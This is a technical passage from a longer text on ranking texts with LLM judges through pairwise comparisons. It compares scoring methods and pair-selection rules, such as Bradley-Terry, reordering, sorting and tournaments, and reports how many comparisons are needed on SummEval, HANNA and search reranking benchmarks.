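s_i = ((N − 1)/N) × (average probability of i − ½)

This score is the average probability, shifted and rescaled in the same way for every item, so the ranking doesn't change. *HodgeRank with Information Maximization for Crowdsourced Pairwise Ranking Aggregation* (2017) describes the same relationship for the Borda count, a voting method that requires complete and balanced data. Least squares extends the Borda count to incomplete data.

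### How much quality 48 of 240 comparisons keep

In 2024, Liusie and colleagues tested these methods on SummEval with five judges that had between 3 and 13 billion parameters. They replayed 48 random comparisons out of the 240 for each article. Dividing each method's average Spearman correlation with the human scores by the same method's value for the full set gives the share it kept:

| Judge | Full-set correlation, using probabilities | Share of wins | Bradley-Terry on verdicts | Average probability | Bradley-Terry on probabilities | Gaussian |
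|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlanT5-3B | 0.443 | 78% | 84% | 87% | 96% | 96% |
| FlanT5-11B | 0.405 | 78% | 84% | 86% | 95% | 95% |
| Llama2-13B | 0.393 | 78% | 84% | 86% | 96% | 95% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.377 | 78% | 84% | 82% | 88% | 87% |
| Llama2-7B | 0.284 | 78% | 84% | 85% | 94% | 94% |

With 48 comparisons, the first three methods miss a 90% target with every judge, while the last two reach it with every judge except Mistral-7B. The number of comparisons needed therefore depends on the scoring method as well as the judge. FlanT5-3B is a better judge than Llama2-13B on the full set, but with 48 comparisons, scoring by share of wins gives a correlation of 0.341 for FlanT5-3B, while using Llama2-13B's probabilities in the Bradley-Terry model gives 0.377.

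Correcting for opponents and using probabilities also improve results more in combination than their separate gains would suggest. For FlanT5-3B, the correction alone adds 6 percentage points to the share of wins and probabilities alone add 9, but together they add 18. This makes sense because correcting for an opponent requires knowing how strong it is, and probabilities measure that more precisely than a few wins and losses.

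The column of 78s in the table is surprising because the judges all lose the same share, even though they differ a lot in how well they agree with people. The loss seems to come from the scoring method and the number of comparisons, and a rough calculation supports this.

Liusie and colleagues judged both orders of each pair by default, so 48 comparisons cover 24 pairs, and a summary meets 3 of the other 15 on average. Imagine a judge whose verdicts all agree with a single ranking. In the full set, its summaries win 0/15, 1/15, and so on up to 15/15 of their comparisons, and these shares have a variance of 0.094. In the partial set, a summary's share also depends on which opponents it happened to meet, which adds a variance of about 0.059. The correlation between the partial and the full shares is then roughly

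√(0.094 / (0.094 + 0.059)) ≈ 0.78

If the random draw is independent of the human scores, a partial ranking keeps about this share of the full ranking's agreement with those scores. The calculation does not depend on how good the judge's ranking is.

The same calculation also works on TopicalChat, a dataset of 60 dialogues with six possible replies each. Liusie and colleagues drew 18 of the 30 possible comparisons for each dialogue. The calculation predicts that the share of wins keeps 89% of the full-set correlation, and it kept between 90% and 91% with the five judges. Real judges contradict themselves, so the close match is probably partly luck. Still, the 78% mostly reflects having 16 candidates with three opponents each, so there is no reason to expect it in an evaluation of a different size.

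The choice of judge matters more when the scores use probabilities. Mistral-7B gains the least from them, and its full-set correlation is slightly lower with probabilities (0.377) than with verdicts (0.381). This may be because its probabilities are often close to 0 or 1, where they add little to the verdict.

### Larger sets of candidates

On the HANNA stories, Liusie and colleagues used the two Llama2 judges and Mistral-7B. These are the Spearman correlations averaged over the nine combinations of three judges and three criteria:

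| Comparisons per story | Average probability | Bradley-Terry on probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.391 | 0.411 |
| 10 | 0.404 | 0.414 |
| 20 | 0.412 | 0.416 |
| 50 | 0.415 | 0.417 |

At five comparisons per story, each one is judged against five others in both orders, which takes 5,280 calls in total. The Bradley-Terry version then has 99% of the correlation it reaches with 50 comparisons per story, and it is about as good as average probability with 20. Its advantage shrinks as comparisons are added because, when each story is compared with many randomly chosen others, they all get a similar mix of strong and weak opponents.

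Results vary widely across the combinations behind the averages. With 50 comparisons per story, the Bradley-Terry version ranges from 0.26 for Mistral-7B on surprise to 0.55 for Llama2-13B on complexity. The Gaussian version often performed similarly but could do badly when comparisons were very scarce.

### Other distributions, and adding single scores

The Gaussian and Bradley-Terry versions differ in how they relate a score difference to a judge probability. In 2025, Fathullah and Gales showed that both are cases of one general formula. Write d for s_i − s_j. Each comparison contributes

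f′(d) × g(f(d))

where f is any increasing function and g is a probability distribution that depends on the judge probability p. Taking f(d) = d and a normal distribution for g gives the Gaussian version. For the Bradley-Terry version, f is the S-shaped function 1/(1 + e^−d) and g is a Beta distribution with parameters p and 1 − p. Then f′ = f(1 − f) and g is proportional to f^(p−1) × (1 − f)^(−p), so the product is proportional to f^p × (1 − f)^(1−p), as before.

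Five combinations of f and g, tested on SummEval with FlanT5-3B, all gave average correlations of 0.423 or 0.424. This test used the full set of comparisons, where the Gaussian and Bradley-Terry versions both rank by average probability, so it could hardly have shown a difference between those two. In a more informative test on partial sets, where a selection rule chose the pairs, the Bradley-Terry version and one of the alternatives performed almost identically at every number of comparisons.

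The choice of method did matter for predicting which articles had a good ranking. Fathullah and Gales measured how often a method was more confident about an article with an above-median correlation than about one with a below-median correlation. This happened 55% of the time with the Gaussian version, barely better than chance, and between 64% and 65% of the time with the other four.

Adding a different kind of judgement improved the ranking itself. Fathullah and Gales asked the same judge to score each summary alone on a numerical scale, such as 1 to 10. If p_c is the judge's probability for score c, the mean and variance of its answer are

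μ = Σ c × p_c

σ² = Σ (c − μ)² × p_c

They then multiplied the likelihood of the comparisons by a normal distribution with this mean and variance for each summary. The comparisons therefore change a summary's final score less when its single score has a low variance.

With all comparisons, combining them with single scores raised the average correlation from 0.423 to 0.432. All four criteria improved, by between 0.004 for fluency and 0.015 for coherence. The single scores take 16 calls per article before the first comparison, so the combined method does worse than comparisons alone when there are few calls. With more calls it does better, and it needs only a fraction of the comparisons to beat the result from the full set of comparisons alone. The gain is small and comes from one fairly weak judge.

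### When the judge returns only verdicts

Liusie and colleagues note that their method is less effective with models that return no token probabilities. The SummEval table gives an idea of the difference. With 48 comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model keeps 84% of the full-set correlation when it uses verdicts and 94% to 96% when it uses probabilities for four of the five judges.

With a full comparison, verdicts can work as well as probabilities or better. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, fitted the verdict and probability versions of Bradley-Terry to all the SummEval comparisons made by eight open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Averaged over the four criteria, verdicts gave the higher correlation for six of the eight models, although some of the differences were tiny. The largest difference was for DeepSeek-LLM-7B, at 0.361 for verdicts and 0.332 for probabilities.

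They explain this by noting that judges contradict themselves, for instance by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. No set of scores can fit such probabilities, so keeping only the verdicts and ignoring the size of the probabilities can remove more noise than information. However, Qian and colleagues got each verdict by averaging the probabilities over both orders of the pair and checking whether the result was above or below 0.5. An API that returns only text gives no probabilities to average, so when the two orders produce contradictory verdicts, the result is a tie.

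With every pair compared, average probability had a correlation of 0.361 for Llama-3.1-8B in Qian and colleagues' results, against 0.453 for the Bradley-Terry model on probabilities. The gap probably measures the benefit of removing position bias rather than a weakness of average probability. With every pair and the same probabilities, the two methods must produce the same ranking, so the gap must come from the inputs. Qian and colleagues fitted the Bradley-Terry model to debiased probabilities, while their formula for average probability uses only the order in which the candidate comes first.

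In *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*, Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026) provide the most useful recent evidence on partial sets of bare verdicts. They asked six open models which of two medical exam questions was harder, and compared the resulting ranking with how difficult real examinees found the questions. Each judge wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict. It saw every pair in both orders, and if its verdicts conflicted, each question got half a win. The researchers fitted a Bradley-Terry model with a weak prior.

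They used questions from two exams, the USMLE for doctors and the PANCE for physician assistants. The best judge, Gemma 4 31B, had these Spearman correlations:

| Comparisons per question | USMLE | PANCE |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.384 | 0.402 |
| 10 | 0.412 | 0.428 |
| 15 | 0.419 | 0.433 |
| 40 | 0.424 | 0.439 |

Most of the six judges reached about 95% of their final correlation with 10 to 15 comparisons per question. With five comparisons, they reached between 78% and 92%, whereas the probabilities on HANNA had reached 99% of their final value at that point. The tasks and judges are too different for an exact comparison, but the difference is in the expected direction. The final correlation is also based on 40 comparisons per question, about 6% of all the USMLE pairs, so the correlation a full comparison would give is unknown. It is probably not much higher, because the curves are nearly flat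 by 40.

More comparisons barely improved the results of a poor judge. Gemma 3 27B had a correlation of 0.056 on the PANCE with five comparisons per question and 0.062 with 40. Its verdicts were close to chance even for questions that differed moderately in difficulty. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that such mistakes are the harmful ones in a Bradley-Terry model. Mistakes between distant candidates compress the scores and make the ranking worse for the same number of comparisons, while mistakes between close candidates don't systematically distort the ranking.

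Xiong and colleagues also tried adding single difficulty ratings to the comparisons, in a regression that included simple features such as question length. The correlation on new questions went from 0.425 to 0.419 on the USMLE and from 0.450 to 0.455 on the PANCE. With 201 and 158 test questions, both changes are too small to mean much, so the benefit that Fathullah and Gales found may not carry over to other tasks.

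One can still get a probability from a judge that returns only text by repeating the query or asking for a number. Repeating a query uses calls that could go to new pairs, which are probably more useful while each candidate has been compared with only a few others.

Asking the judge to state a probability takes no extra calls, and in Landesberg's test the stated probabilities were more realistic than the token probabilities. This doesn't show that stated probabilities produce a good ranking from fewer comparisons, because a judge's probabilities can be realistic even when it puts the candidates in the wrong order.

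## Choosing which pair to judge next

Drawing pairs at random wastes some comparisons. If summary A has clearly beaten B, and B has clearly beaten C, comparing A and C is unlikely to change the ranking. A selection rule uses the results so far to choose a pair that is more likely to change it.

Fathullah and Gales run their selection rules in a loop:

1. Fit scores to the comparisons made so far.
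2. Estimate how uncertain those scores are.
3. Use the rule to pick a pair.
4. Ask the judge about that pair, add the answer to the data and go back to step 1.

Before the first comparison there are no judgements to fit, so the method starts from a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1 for every score. The loop runs until the budget runs out or a stopping rule is met.

### Estimating the uncertainty

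The Bradley-Terry model gives the best-fitting scores but not how far off they might be. One way to find out is to move a score away from its best-fitting value and see how quickly the data become less probable. The faster the probability drops, the more precisely the comparisons determine that score.

The Laplace approximation turns this into a formula. It replaces the true distribution of the scores with a normal distribution that has the same peak and the same curvature there:

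μ = the scores s that maximise ln p(s | comparisons)

Σ⁻¹ = −(the matrix of second derivatives of ln p(s | comparisons) at μ)

The diagonal of Σ holds the variance of each score, and the other entries hold the covariances. A ranking depends on differences between scores, and the variance of the difference between i and j is

V_ij = Σ_ii + Σ_jj − 2Σ_ij

For the Bradley-Terry model the second derivatives are simple. Each comparison between i and j has a weight

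w_ij = P(i beats j) × P(j beats i)

which comes from the current scores. The diagonal entry of Σ⁻¹ for candidate i is the sum of the weights of its comparisons, plus 1 for the prior. The entry for i and j is minus the total weight of the comparisons between them. The weight is 0.25 when two scores are equal and about 0.10 when one leads by 2, so comparisons between close candidates reduce the uncertainty more.

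The judge's answers affect Σ only through the fitted scores. A consistent judge and one that contradicts itself therefore give the same Σ if they compare the same pairs and their fitted scores match. Σ measures the uncertainty caused by missing comparisons, not the judge's unreliability.

### The selection rules

The simplest rule is to pick pairs at random. It needs no calculation, and the judge can answer all the questions in parallel.

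Liusie and colleagues proposed a planned alternative for the Gaussian version of the model in 2024. With one row in the matrix W for each comparison, the probability density at the best-fitting scores is proportional to √det(WᵀW). A larger determinant means that the scores are less uncertain. Searching for the best set of K pairs would take too long, so they add one pair at a time. If A = (WᵀW)⁻¹, adding a comparison between i and j multiplies the determinant by 1 + A_ii + A_jj − 2A_ij. The greedy rule therefore picks the pair with the largest

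A_ii + A_jj − 2A_ij

The determinant is also the number of ways to choose N − 1 of the comparisons that still link all the candidates. If the judge has compared A with B and B with C, there is one way. Repeating A and B would raise this to two, and comparing A with C would raise it to three, so the rule picks A and C. In general, the rule favours pairs connected by few chains of comparisons, or only by long ones. The formula doesn't use the judge's answers, so a researcher can plan the whole schedule before the first call.

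The same reasoning for the Bradley-Terry model gives the minimum uncertainty rule, which picks the pair with the largest

w_ij × V_ij

This favours pairs with close scores and an uncertain difference. It is the older rule that Fathullah and Gales use as their baseline. They propose two others. The variance rule drops the weight and picks the largest V_ij, whether or not the scores are close. The reordering rule picks the pair that is most likely to be in the wrong order. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, this probability is

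Φ(−|μ_i − μ_j| / √V_ij)

It is largest where V_ij / (μ_i − μ_j)² is largest.

These three rules all multiply V_ij by a factor that depends on the gap between the two scores:

| Gap between scores | Minimum uncertainty | Variance | Reordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.235 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.197 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 1 | 0.25 |

As the gap grows from 0.5 to 2, the factor falls by a little more than half under minimum uncertainty and to a sixteenth of its value under reordering. The reordering rule therefore concentrates much more on close pairs. In the coherence test with FlanT5-3B, it reached the 90% target with about a third as many comparisons as minimum uncertainty.

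Fathullah and Gales also tried dividing V_ij by other powers of the gap in the same test. Ignoring the gap, as the variance rule does, gave worse results. Most of the other powers performed about equally well, and the square root of the gap was slightly better than the square. Taking the gap into account seems to matter more than the exact power.

### One step with three candidates

Suppose the judge compares A with B and B with C once each, giving A a probability of 0.6 against B and B a probability of 0.8 against C. Without the prior, the Bradley-Terry model fits both answers exactly. A leads B by ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 and B leads C by ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, so A leads C by 1.79.

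The weights of the two comparisons are 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. In this chain, the variance of the difference between two directly compared items is one divided by the weight of their comparison, and variances along the chain add. The variances are therefore 4.17 for A and B, 6.25 for B and C, and 10.42 for A and C.

| Pair | Gap | V | w × V | V / gap² | Chance of wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
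| A and B | 0.41 | 4.17 | 1.00 | 25.3 | 42% |
| B and C | 1.39 | 6.25 | 1.00 | 3.3 | 29% |
| A and C | 1.79 | 10.42 | 1.28 | 3.2 | 29% |

The variance rule and minimum uncertainty both pick A and C, the pair the judge hasn't seen. The reordering rule picks A and B. The judge has already compared them once, but which one ranks higher is still almost a 50-50 guess, so the next call shows them in the opposite order.

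This also shows a risk of the reordering rule. If pairs could be repeated without limit and the scores stayed the same, the rule would keep picking A and B until the judge had compared them eight times. Judge probabilities from token weights hardly change between runs, so most of those calls would be wasted, and it makes sense to exclude pairs the judge has already seen in both orders.

### Planned pairs against random pairs

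Liusie and colleagues compared the greedy determinant rule with random pairs on SummEval, using 48 of the 240 comparisons. These are the gains in average Spearman correlation with human scores across their five judges:

| Scoring method | Gain from planned pairs |
|---|---|
| Share of wins | 0.014 to 0.019 |
| Average probability | 0.005 to 0.011 |
| Bradley-Terry on probabilities | 0.005 to 0.008 |
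| Gaussian | 0.005 to 0.011 |

Planning which pairs to judge brings small gains but requires no extra calls. The gains are small partly because random pairs already do well. With Bradley-Terry on probabilities, random pairs fall short of the full set by 0.016 to 0.045, and planned pairs close 18% to 38% of that gap. The gains become negligible as the number of comparisons grows.

With random pairs, switching from share of wins to Bradley-Terry on probabilities adds between 0.035 and 0.086, so a researcher who can improve only the scoring method or the choice of pairs should improve the scoring method.

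Liusie and colleagues also found that the minimum uncertainty rule did better than the determinant rule when there were few comparisons. But the minimum uncertainty rule takes more computing because it requires refitting the scores after every answer, while the determinant rule only needs a quick update of the matrix A.

### Why batches can do worse than random pairs

Refitting the scores after every answer is slow with many candidates. On the 1,056 HANNA stories, Fathullah and Gales therefore picked pairs in batches of 100 or 400 and refitted after each batch. They used Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B as judges and stopped at about 11,140 comparisons, 1% of the full set.

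With both judges, choosing pairs by minimum uncertainty did worse than choosing them at random. Smaller batches improved the minimum uncertainty rule's results, but it still did much worse than the reordering rule, which worked far better with batches.

Fathullah and Gales attribute the failure to a lack of diversity within each batch. The program chooses all 400 pairs in a batch with the same Σ. A story that has appeared in very few comparisons has an uncertain score, so V is large for all 1,055 pairs that include it, and many of them go to the top of the list. The batch may then contain hundreds of comparisons with that story, even though the first ten or so would have determined its score fairly well. With batches of 400, the program refits the scores only 28 times in the whole run, so it can rarely correct this.

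The reordering rule is probably more robust because its factor falls quickly as the gap grows. Only a story's pairings with its closest neighbours rank high on the list, so a batch has to include many different stories.

There is a fairly cheap way to keep a batch diverse. A comparison between i and j reduces V_ij to

V_ij / (1 + w_ij V_ij)

The update to Σ depends on the current scores but not on the judge's answer. A program can therefore pick a pair, update Σ before the judge answers, pick the next pair, and send the whole batch to the judge at the end. A simpler fix is to limit how often a story can appear in one batch.

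### Simulations with a known true ranking

When human scores are the reference, it is hard to tell a bad selection rule from a bad judge. Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* by simulating items with known abilities. Their work is about schools, where teachers compare pairs of essays instead of marking each one.

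They simulated between 5 and 25 items, with 5 to 30 times as many comparisons as items, and ran each setting 50 times. The items' abilities had a standard deviation of about 15. In each comparison, an item's performance was its ability plus random noise, and the item with the better performance won. The standard deviation of the noise ranged from almost 0 to 10, so for two randomly chosen items, roughly 90% of verdicts are right when it is 5, and 81% when it is 10.

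Two of their six rules were random pairs and pairs without repeats. The entropy rule picks the pair whose winner is least certain, which makes it similar to the reordering rule. The other three use a method called the knowledge gradient. For every possible pair, the program imagines both outcomes, updates the scores for each, and calculates how much some measure U would improve on average:

P(i beats j) × U(if i wins) + P(j beats i) × U(if j wins) − U(now)

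One version measures how much the ranking changes, another measures how uncertain the ranks are, and the third, KG-SSR, measures how far apart the scores are relative to their uncertainty.

The entropy rule produced the most accurate rankings at every noise level up to 5, but KG-SSR was better at a noise level of 10. Jayasinghe and colleagues suggest that when verdicts are very noisy, the entropy rule selects pairs that look uncertain only because of the noise. The knowledge-gradient rule based on rank uncertainty did worst of the six at a noise level of 5, despite requiring more calculation.

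The best rules also left many pairs unjudged. With 15 items, 450 comparisons and a noise level of 5, the entropy rule used only 49% of the 105 pairs and KG-SSR used 66%. The paper's proof that the scores converge to the true ones requires the judge to keep seeing every pair, so these rules don't meet its conditions. Picking a random pair 20% of the time raised the shares to 72% and 81%, but didn't make the rankings more accurate.

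In another test, with ten items, 100 comparisons and a noise level of 5, the researchers replaced some verdicts with coin flips. The median ranking from the entropy rule had about 4.4% of pairs (2 of 45) in the wrong order, both when none of the verdicts were coin flips and when 30% were.

These results are probably too optimistic for an LLM judge. The simulation draws new noise each time it repeats a comparison, so repeats gradually reveal the right order, but an LLM judge would often make the same mistake every time. In the test with 15 items, the entropy rule compared each pair it used almost nine times on average.

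### Sorting texts

Sorting algorithms also choose which pair to compare next. Merge sort needs at most 49 comparisons to put 16 summaries in order, while the full comparison needs 120. No algorithm can guarantee the right order of N items with fewer than log₂(N!) verdicts, because each verdict at best halves the number of possible rankings. The minimum is therefore 45 verdicts for 16 summaries and about 9,090 for the 1,056 HANNA stories.

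The saving depends on consistent verdicts. Once A has beaten B and B has beaten C, a sorting algorithm places A above C without having the judge compare them, even if the judge would have preferred C to A.

A wrong verdict can therefore change the ranking a lot. Quicksort starts by comparing every candidate with one of them, the pivot, and then sorts the winners and the losers separately. Suppose the pivot is the ninth best of 16 summaries, and the judge wrongly prefers it to the best one. The best summary goes into the losing group and can't finish higher than ninth, even if all the other verdicts are right. In that case, the Spearman correlation with the true ranking falls from 1 to 0.89. In a full comparison, the same mistake would only take away one of the best summary's 15 wins.

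Sorting also sometimes needs more judgements than other methods. On HANNA, Liusie and colleagues got close to their final correlation with 5,280 calls, while sorting needs 9,090 verdicts. It helped that they used the judge's probabilities, and that swapping neighbouring stories in the ranking barely changes a correlation over 1,056 stories.

One compromise is to sort the list several times and fit a Bradley-Terry model to all the verdicts. Sorting directs many comparisons to close candidates, and the model can average out some of the judge's mistakes.

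### Knockout tournaments

A knockout tournament needs only N − 1 judgements to pick a winner from N texts, or 15 for 16 texts. The judge compares random pairs, and the winners go on to the next round. This ranks the other texts poorly, because half of the texts are eliminated after one match. It can also miss the best text. If the best of 16 texts has an 80% chance of winning each match, it wins all four rounds only 41% of the time.

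*Knockout LLM Assessment* (Sandan, Dinh and Niehues, 2025) gets more information from each match by having the judge score both texts. A text's final score is the average over all its matches. A text that loses in the first round still gets a score, so one wrong verdict affects the results less.

Three Llama models judged university exam answers and machine translations, both one text at a time and in a tournament. The average Pearson correlation with expert scores was 0.405 when the judge scored each text alone, 0.441 with the tournament, and 0.475 when the tournament showed the judge each pair in both orders. With only one order, the tournament takes one call fewer than scoring each text alone, so the improvement from 0.405 to 0.441 requires no extra calls.

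The strongest judge, Llama 3.1 70B, did worse in the tournament on translations, which the average doesn't show. Its correlation was 0.397 when it scored each translation alone and 0.268 in the tournament with both orders. Sandan and colleagues suggest that judging a translation is simple enough for this model that it doesn't need a second text, which may only add noise.

Extra matches didn't reliably improve the scores either. With each pair judged in both orders, scores for exam answers that got past the first round had a higher correlation with expert scores (0.56) than scores for those that didn't (0.48). For translations, the correlation was lower for those that got past the first round (0.15) than for those that didn't (0.23). But the two groups contain different texts, and the ones that advance are probably closer in quality, which by itself can lower a correlation.

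Tournaments between models work differently, because each match can cover many prompts.

### Reranking search results

Search systems often use an LLM to improve the order of documents found by a simpler method. Qin, Jagerman and colleagues did this with pairwise comparisons in *Large Language Models are Effective Text Rankers with Pairwise Ranking Prompting*. To sort N documents, they used heapsort, which takes on the order of N log N comparisons, and repeated passes of bubble sort, which take about N comparisons each.

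Figueiredo Paschmann, Kaplan and colleagues (2026), in *Active Learners as Efficient PRP Rerankers*, argue that sorting is the wrong method because the judge's verdicts are too inconsistent. Their judge, Flan-T5-XL, changed its preference in 20.6% of about 1.2 million pairs when they swapped the order of the two documents. They instead treat the task as active learning, where the program chooses the comparisons that help most in finding the top ten documents.

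Their best method is an algorithm that Mohajer, Suh and Elmahdy published in 2017. It splits the 100 documents into ten groups and runs a small tournament in each. The ten winners then compete. The best one takes first place in the ranking, and a new winner from its group replaces it.

To halve the number of judgements, the researchers also tried asking about each pair only once, in a random order. Averaged over the two orders, this gives the same result as a debiased comparison. Position bias still affects each verdict, but it no longer systematically favours the same candidate.

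The table shows results for this one-call method on two sets of web searches. The measure is NDCG@10, which is 100 when the most relevant documents are at the top in the right order. The original search order scored 49.3.

| Calls | Bubble sort | Quicksort | Heapsort | Tournament method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 55.9 | 54.5 | 6.6 | 61.4 |
| 200 | 59.8 | 55.3 | 50.2 | 67.7 |
| 300 | 62.0 | 57.6 | 68.5 | 68.0 |
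| 500 | 65.4 | 63.8 | 68.7 | 68.0 |

The tournament method is best up to 200 calls, and heapsort has caught up by 300. At 100 calls, heapsort is far worse than not using the judge at all, probably because it leaves the list half rearranged. Stopping early can also be a problem for bubble sort, because a pass that carries the best document from the bottom of the list to the top takes 99 comparisons, or 198 calls if the judge sees both orders. With both orders, bubble sort had made no improvement after 150 calls, but its score rose to 56.4 at 200.

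The tournament method has the same problem with both orders. At 150 calls it scored 30.1, well below the original search order's score, but at 300 calls it scored 66.1, compared with 56.4 for bubble sort.

Tolerance of noise may not explain the advantage. The method makes only one comparison per match, so a wrong verdict can eliminate a good document. It may do better mainly because it looks only for the top documents, while quicksort also orders the rest. When the researchers measured the top 50 instead of the top 10, bubble sort did better than the method at 350 calls and above. So the advantage may not carry over to a correlation, which covers the whole ranking.

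The two-call method also counts document i as the winner only if the judge prefers it in both orders, so a contradiction counts as a win for j. Contradictions occur in a fifth of pairs, so many results depend on which document the program happens to call i. This weakness could explain why one call did so well.

Across seven search collections, the tournament method with one call per pair scored the same as quicksort with two (56.8) and used about a seventh of the calls, 232 against 1,669. Part of this saving comes from judging each pair once instead of twice. With two calls per pair, the tournament used 399 calls, about a quarter of quicksort's total, and scored 55.8.

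Bubble sort did better than either, scoring 60.4 with 941 calls. Almost all of its lead over the one-call tournament comes from two collections where the original search order was better than the tournament's ranking. Bubble sort made only enough passes to fill the top ten, which probably preserved more of the original order, an advantage when the judge is wrong.

### What the theory guarantees

If every verdict is right, sorting N items needs about N log N comparisons. Feige, Raghavan, Peleg and Upfal proved in 1994 that on the order of N log N comparisons are still enough when verdicts are sometimes wrong. They assume each verdict is right with a fixed probability above one half, and that errors are independent even when the same pair is judged again.

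An LLM judge often repeats its mistakes, so a 2008 result by Braverman and Mossel is more relevant. In their setting, repeating a comparison always gives the same answer. About N log N comparisons are still enough to produce a ranking in which, with high probability, no candidate is more than about log N places from its true position. The result requires errors on different pairs to be independent. A judge that always prefers longer texts violates this assumption, and no rule for choosing pairs can correct its errors.

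*Active Learning Ranking from Pairwise Preferences with Almost Optimal Query Complexity* makes no assumption about the noise and allows preferences to form cycles, in which case even the best ranking contradicts some verdicts. The goal is to find the ranking that contradicts the fewest of the judge's possible verdicts, which is close to the task of matching a full comparison. An adaptive algorithm can come within a fraction ε of that minimum using N comparisons multiplied by a power of log N and a factor that depends on ε. The paper proves that no method that picks its pairs in advance can do as well.

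Adaptive selection helps most when the goal is the exact order. If the judge gives only verdicts, even a perfect judge has to compare each pair of neighbours in the ranking directly, because no other comparison can show which of the two is better. Sixteen summaries form 120 pairs, and a random half of those includes all 15 neighbouring pairs less than once in 30,000 draws, while merge sort finds them with at most 49 comparisons. Reaching 90% of the full correlation is much easier, since many neighbours can be in the wrong order. Random pairs can then be good enough, especially when the judge gives probabilities.

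## Measured budgets by criterion and by judge size

Fathullah and Gales probably give the most detailed 90% budgets for LLM judges, meaning the number of comparisons a judge needs to reach 90% of the correlation it gets using all 240. They tested FlanT5-3B and the 3, 7 and 14 billion parameter versions of Qwen2.5 on SummEval, and computed scores by applying the Bradley-Terry model to the judges' probabilities.

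In the first table, each comparison shows the judge a pair in one order:

| Judge | Selection rule | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlanT5-3B | Minimum uncertainty | 82.8 ± 9.8 | 39.4 ± 6.2 | 30.3 ± 9.6 | 61.4 ± 8.7 |
| FlanT5-3B | Variance | – | 17.8 ± 2.7 | 13.8 ± 7.6 | 27.5 ± 6.7 |
| FlanT5-3B | Reordering | 28.1 ± 3.4 | 17.7 ± 1.9 | 18.8 ± 8.1 | 22.2 ± 4.2 |
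| Qwen2.5-3B | Minimum uncertainty | – | 39.9 ± 3.2 | 45.7 ± 6.3 | 71.2 ± 7.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Variance | – | 24.6 ± 3.6 | 27.2 ± 6.6 | 53.9 ± 8.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Reordering | – | 23.3 ± 2.2 | 24.6 ± 2.4 | 34.8 ± 5.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Minimum uncertainty | 73.1 ± 9.0 | 46.9 ± 5.6 | 60.8 ± 13.3 | 71.8 ± 8.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Variance | – | 36.6 ± 9.6 | 52.0 ± 19.6 | 63.4 ± 10.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Reordering | 35.6 ± 5.7 | 27.4 ± 2.7 | 31.6 ± 5.0 | 29.4 ± 4.3 |
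| Qwen2.5-14B | Minimum uncertainty | 75.9 ± 7.7 | 50.2 ± 6.0 | 64.2 ± 12.7 | 67.6 ± 9.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Variance | 59.7 ± 12.6 | 36.2 ± 8.0 | 61.0 ± 14.3 | 51.0 ± 9.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Reordering | 28.1 ± 2.6 | 25.6 ± 2.5 | 34.2 ± 4.9 | 26.1 ± 2.7 |

The second table is for debiased comparisons, which take two calls each:

| Judge | Selection rule | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
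|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlanT5-3B | Minimum uncertainty | 59.6 ± 8.7 | 27.1 ± 7.1 | 23.9 ± 6.1 | 46.8 ± 4.6 |
| FlanT5-3B | Variance | – | 14.3 ± 2.5 | 16.7 ± 2.3 | 19.7 ± 1.7 |
| FlanT5-3B | Reordering | 20.4 ± 1.7 | 14.2 ± 2.3 | 16.1 ± 3.9 | 18.6 ± 2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Minimum uncertainty | – | 35.9 ± 4.2 | 43.7 ± 6.8 | 63.1 ± 7.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Variance | – | 16.7 ± 2.8 | 21.8 ± 4.2 | 24.5 ± 3.1 |
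| Qwen2.5-3B | Reordering | – | 16.1 ± 2.6 | 18.9 ± 3.1 | 24.3 ± 4.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Minimum uncertainty | 61.0 ± 9.3 | 46.8 ± 8.3 | 50.9 ± 9.3 | 60.3 ± 11.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Variance | – | 20.6 ± 4.2 | 23.2 ± 5.9 | 31.8 ± 5.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Reordering | 21.5 ± 4.3 | 20.1 ± 2.5 | 20.5 ± 3.9 | 21.4 ± 2.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Minimum uncertainty | 67.0 ± 5.0 | 48.8 ± 7.4 | 62.0 ± 9.1 | 61.6 ± 9.3 |
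| Qwen2.5-14B | Variance | 27.6 ± 4.5 | 22.8 ± 2.4 | 31.6 ± 9.5 | 31.4 ± 6.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Reordering | 20.6 ± 2.0 | 19.9 ± 2.1 | 23.1 ± 3.2 | 20.1 ± 1.6 |

Both tables omit the coherence values marked with a dash.

The two tables have the same targets. The full set contains both orders of every pair, so each summary appears 15 times in first place and 15 times in second. Averaging the two orders doesn't change the sum of a summary's probabilities, and this sum determines the ranking in a full comparison.

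### How much the selection rule matters

The selection rule has the largest effect. Switching from minimum uncertainty to the reordering rule cuts the number of comparisons by 33% (FlanT5-3B on fluency, debiased) to 69% (Qwen2.5-14B on coherence, debiased). Fathullah and Gales report a reduction of about 50% in their abstract. Most of the differences are much larger than the spreads, but the ranges overlap for FlanT5-3B on fluency (30.3 ± 9.6 and 18.8 ± 8.1).

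Debiasing has a smaller effect on the number of comparisons. It saves 14% to 40% with the reordering rule and almost nothing to 31% with minimum uncertainty. The variance rule gains more when a Qwen model is the judge, saving 20% to 55%.

This may be because the variance rule tends to select new pairs, so the position bias in the first answer remains. The reordering rule more often repeats a close pair in the opposite order, which cancels some of the bias.

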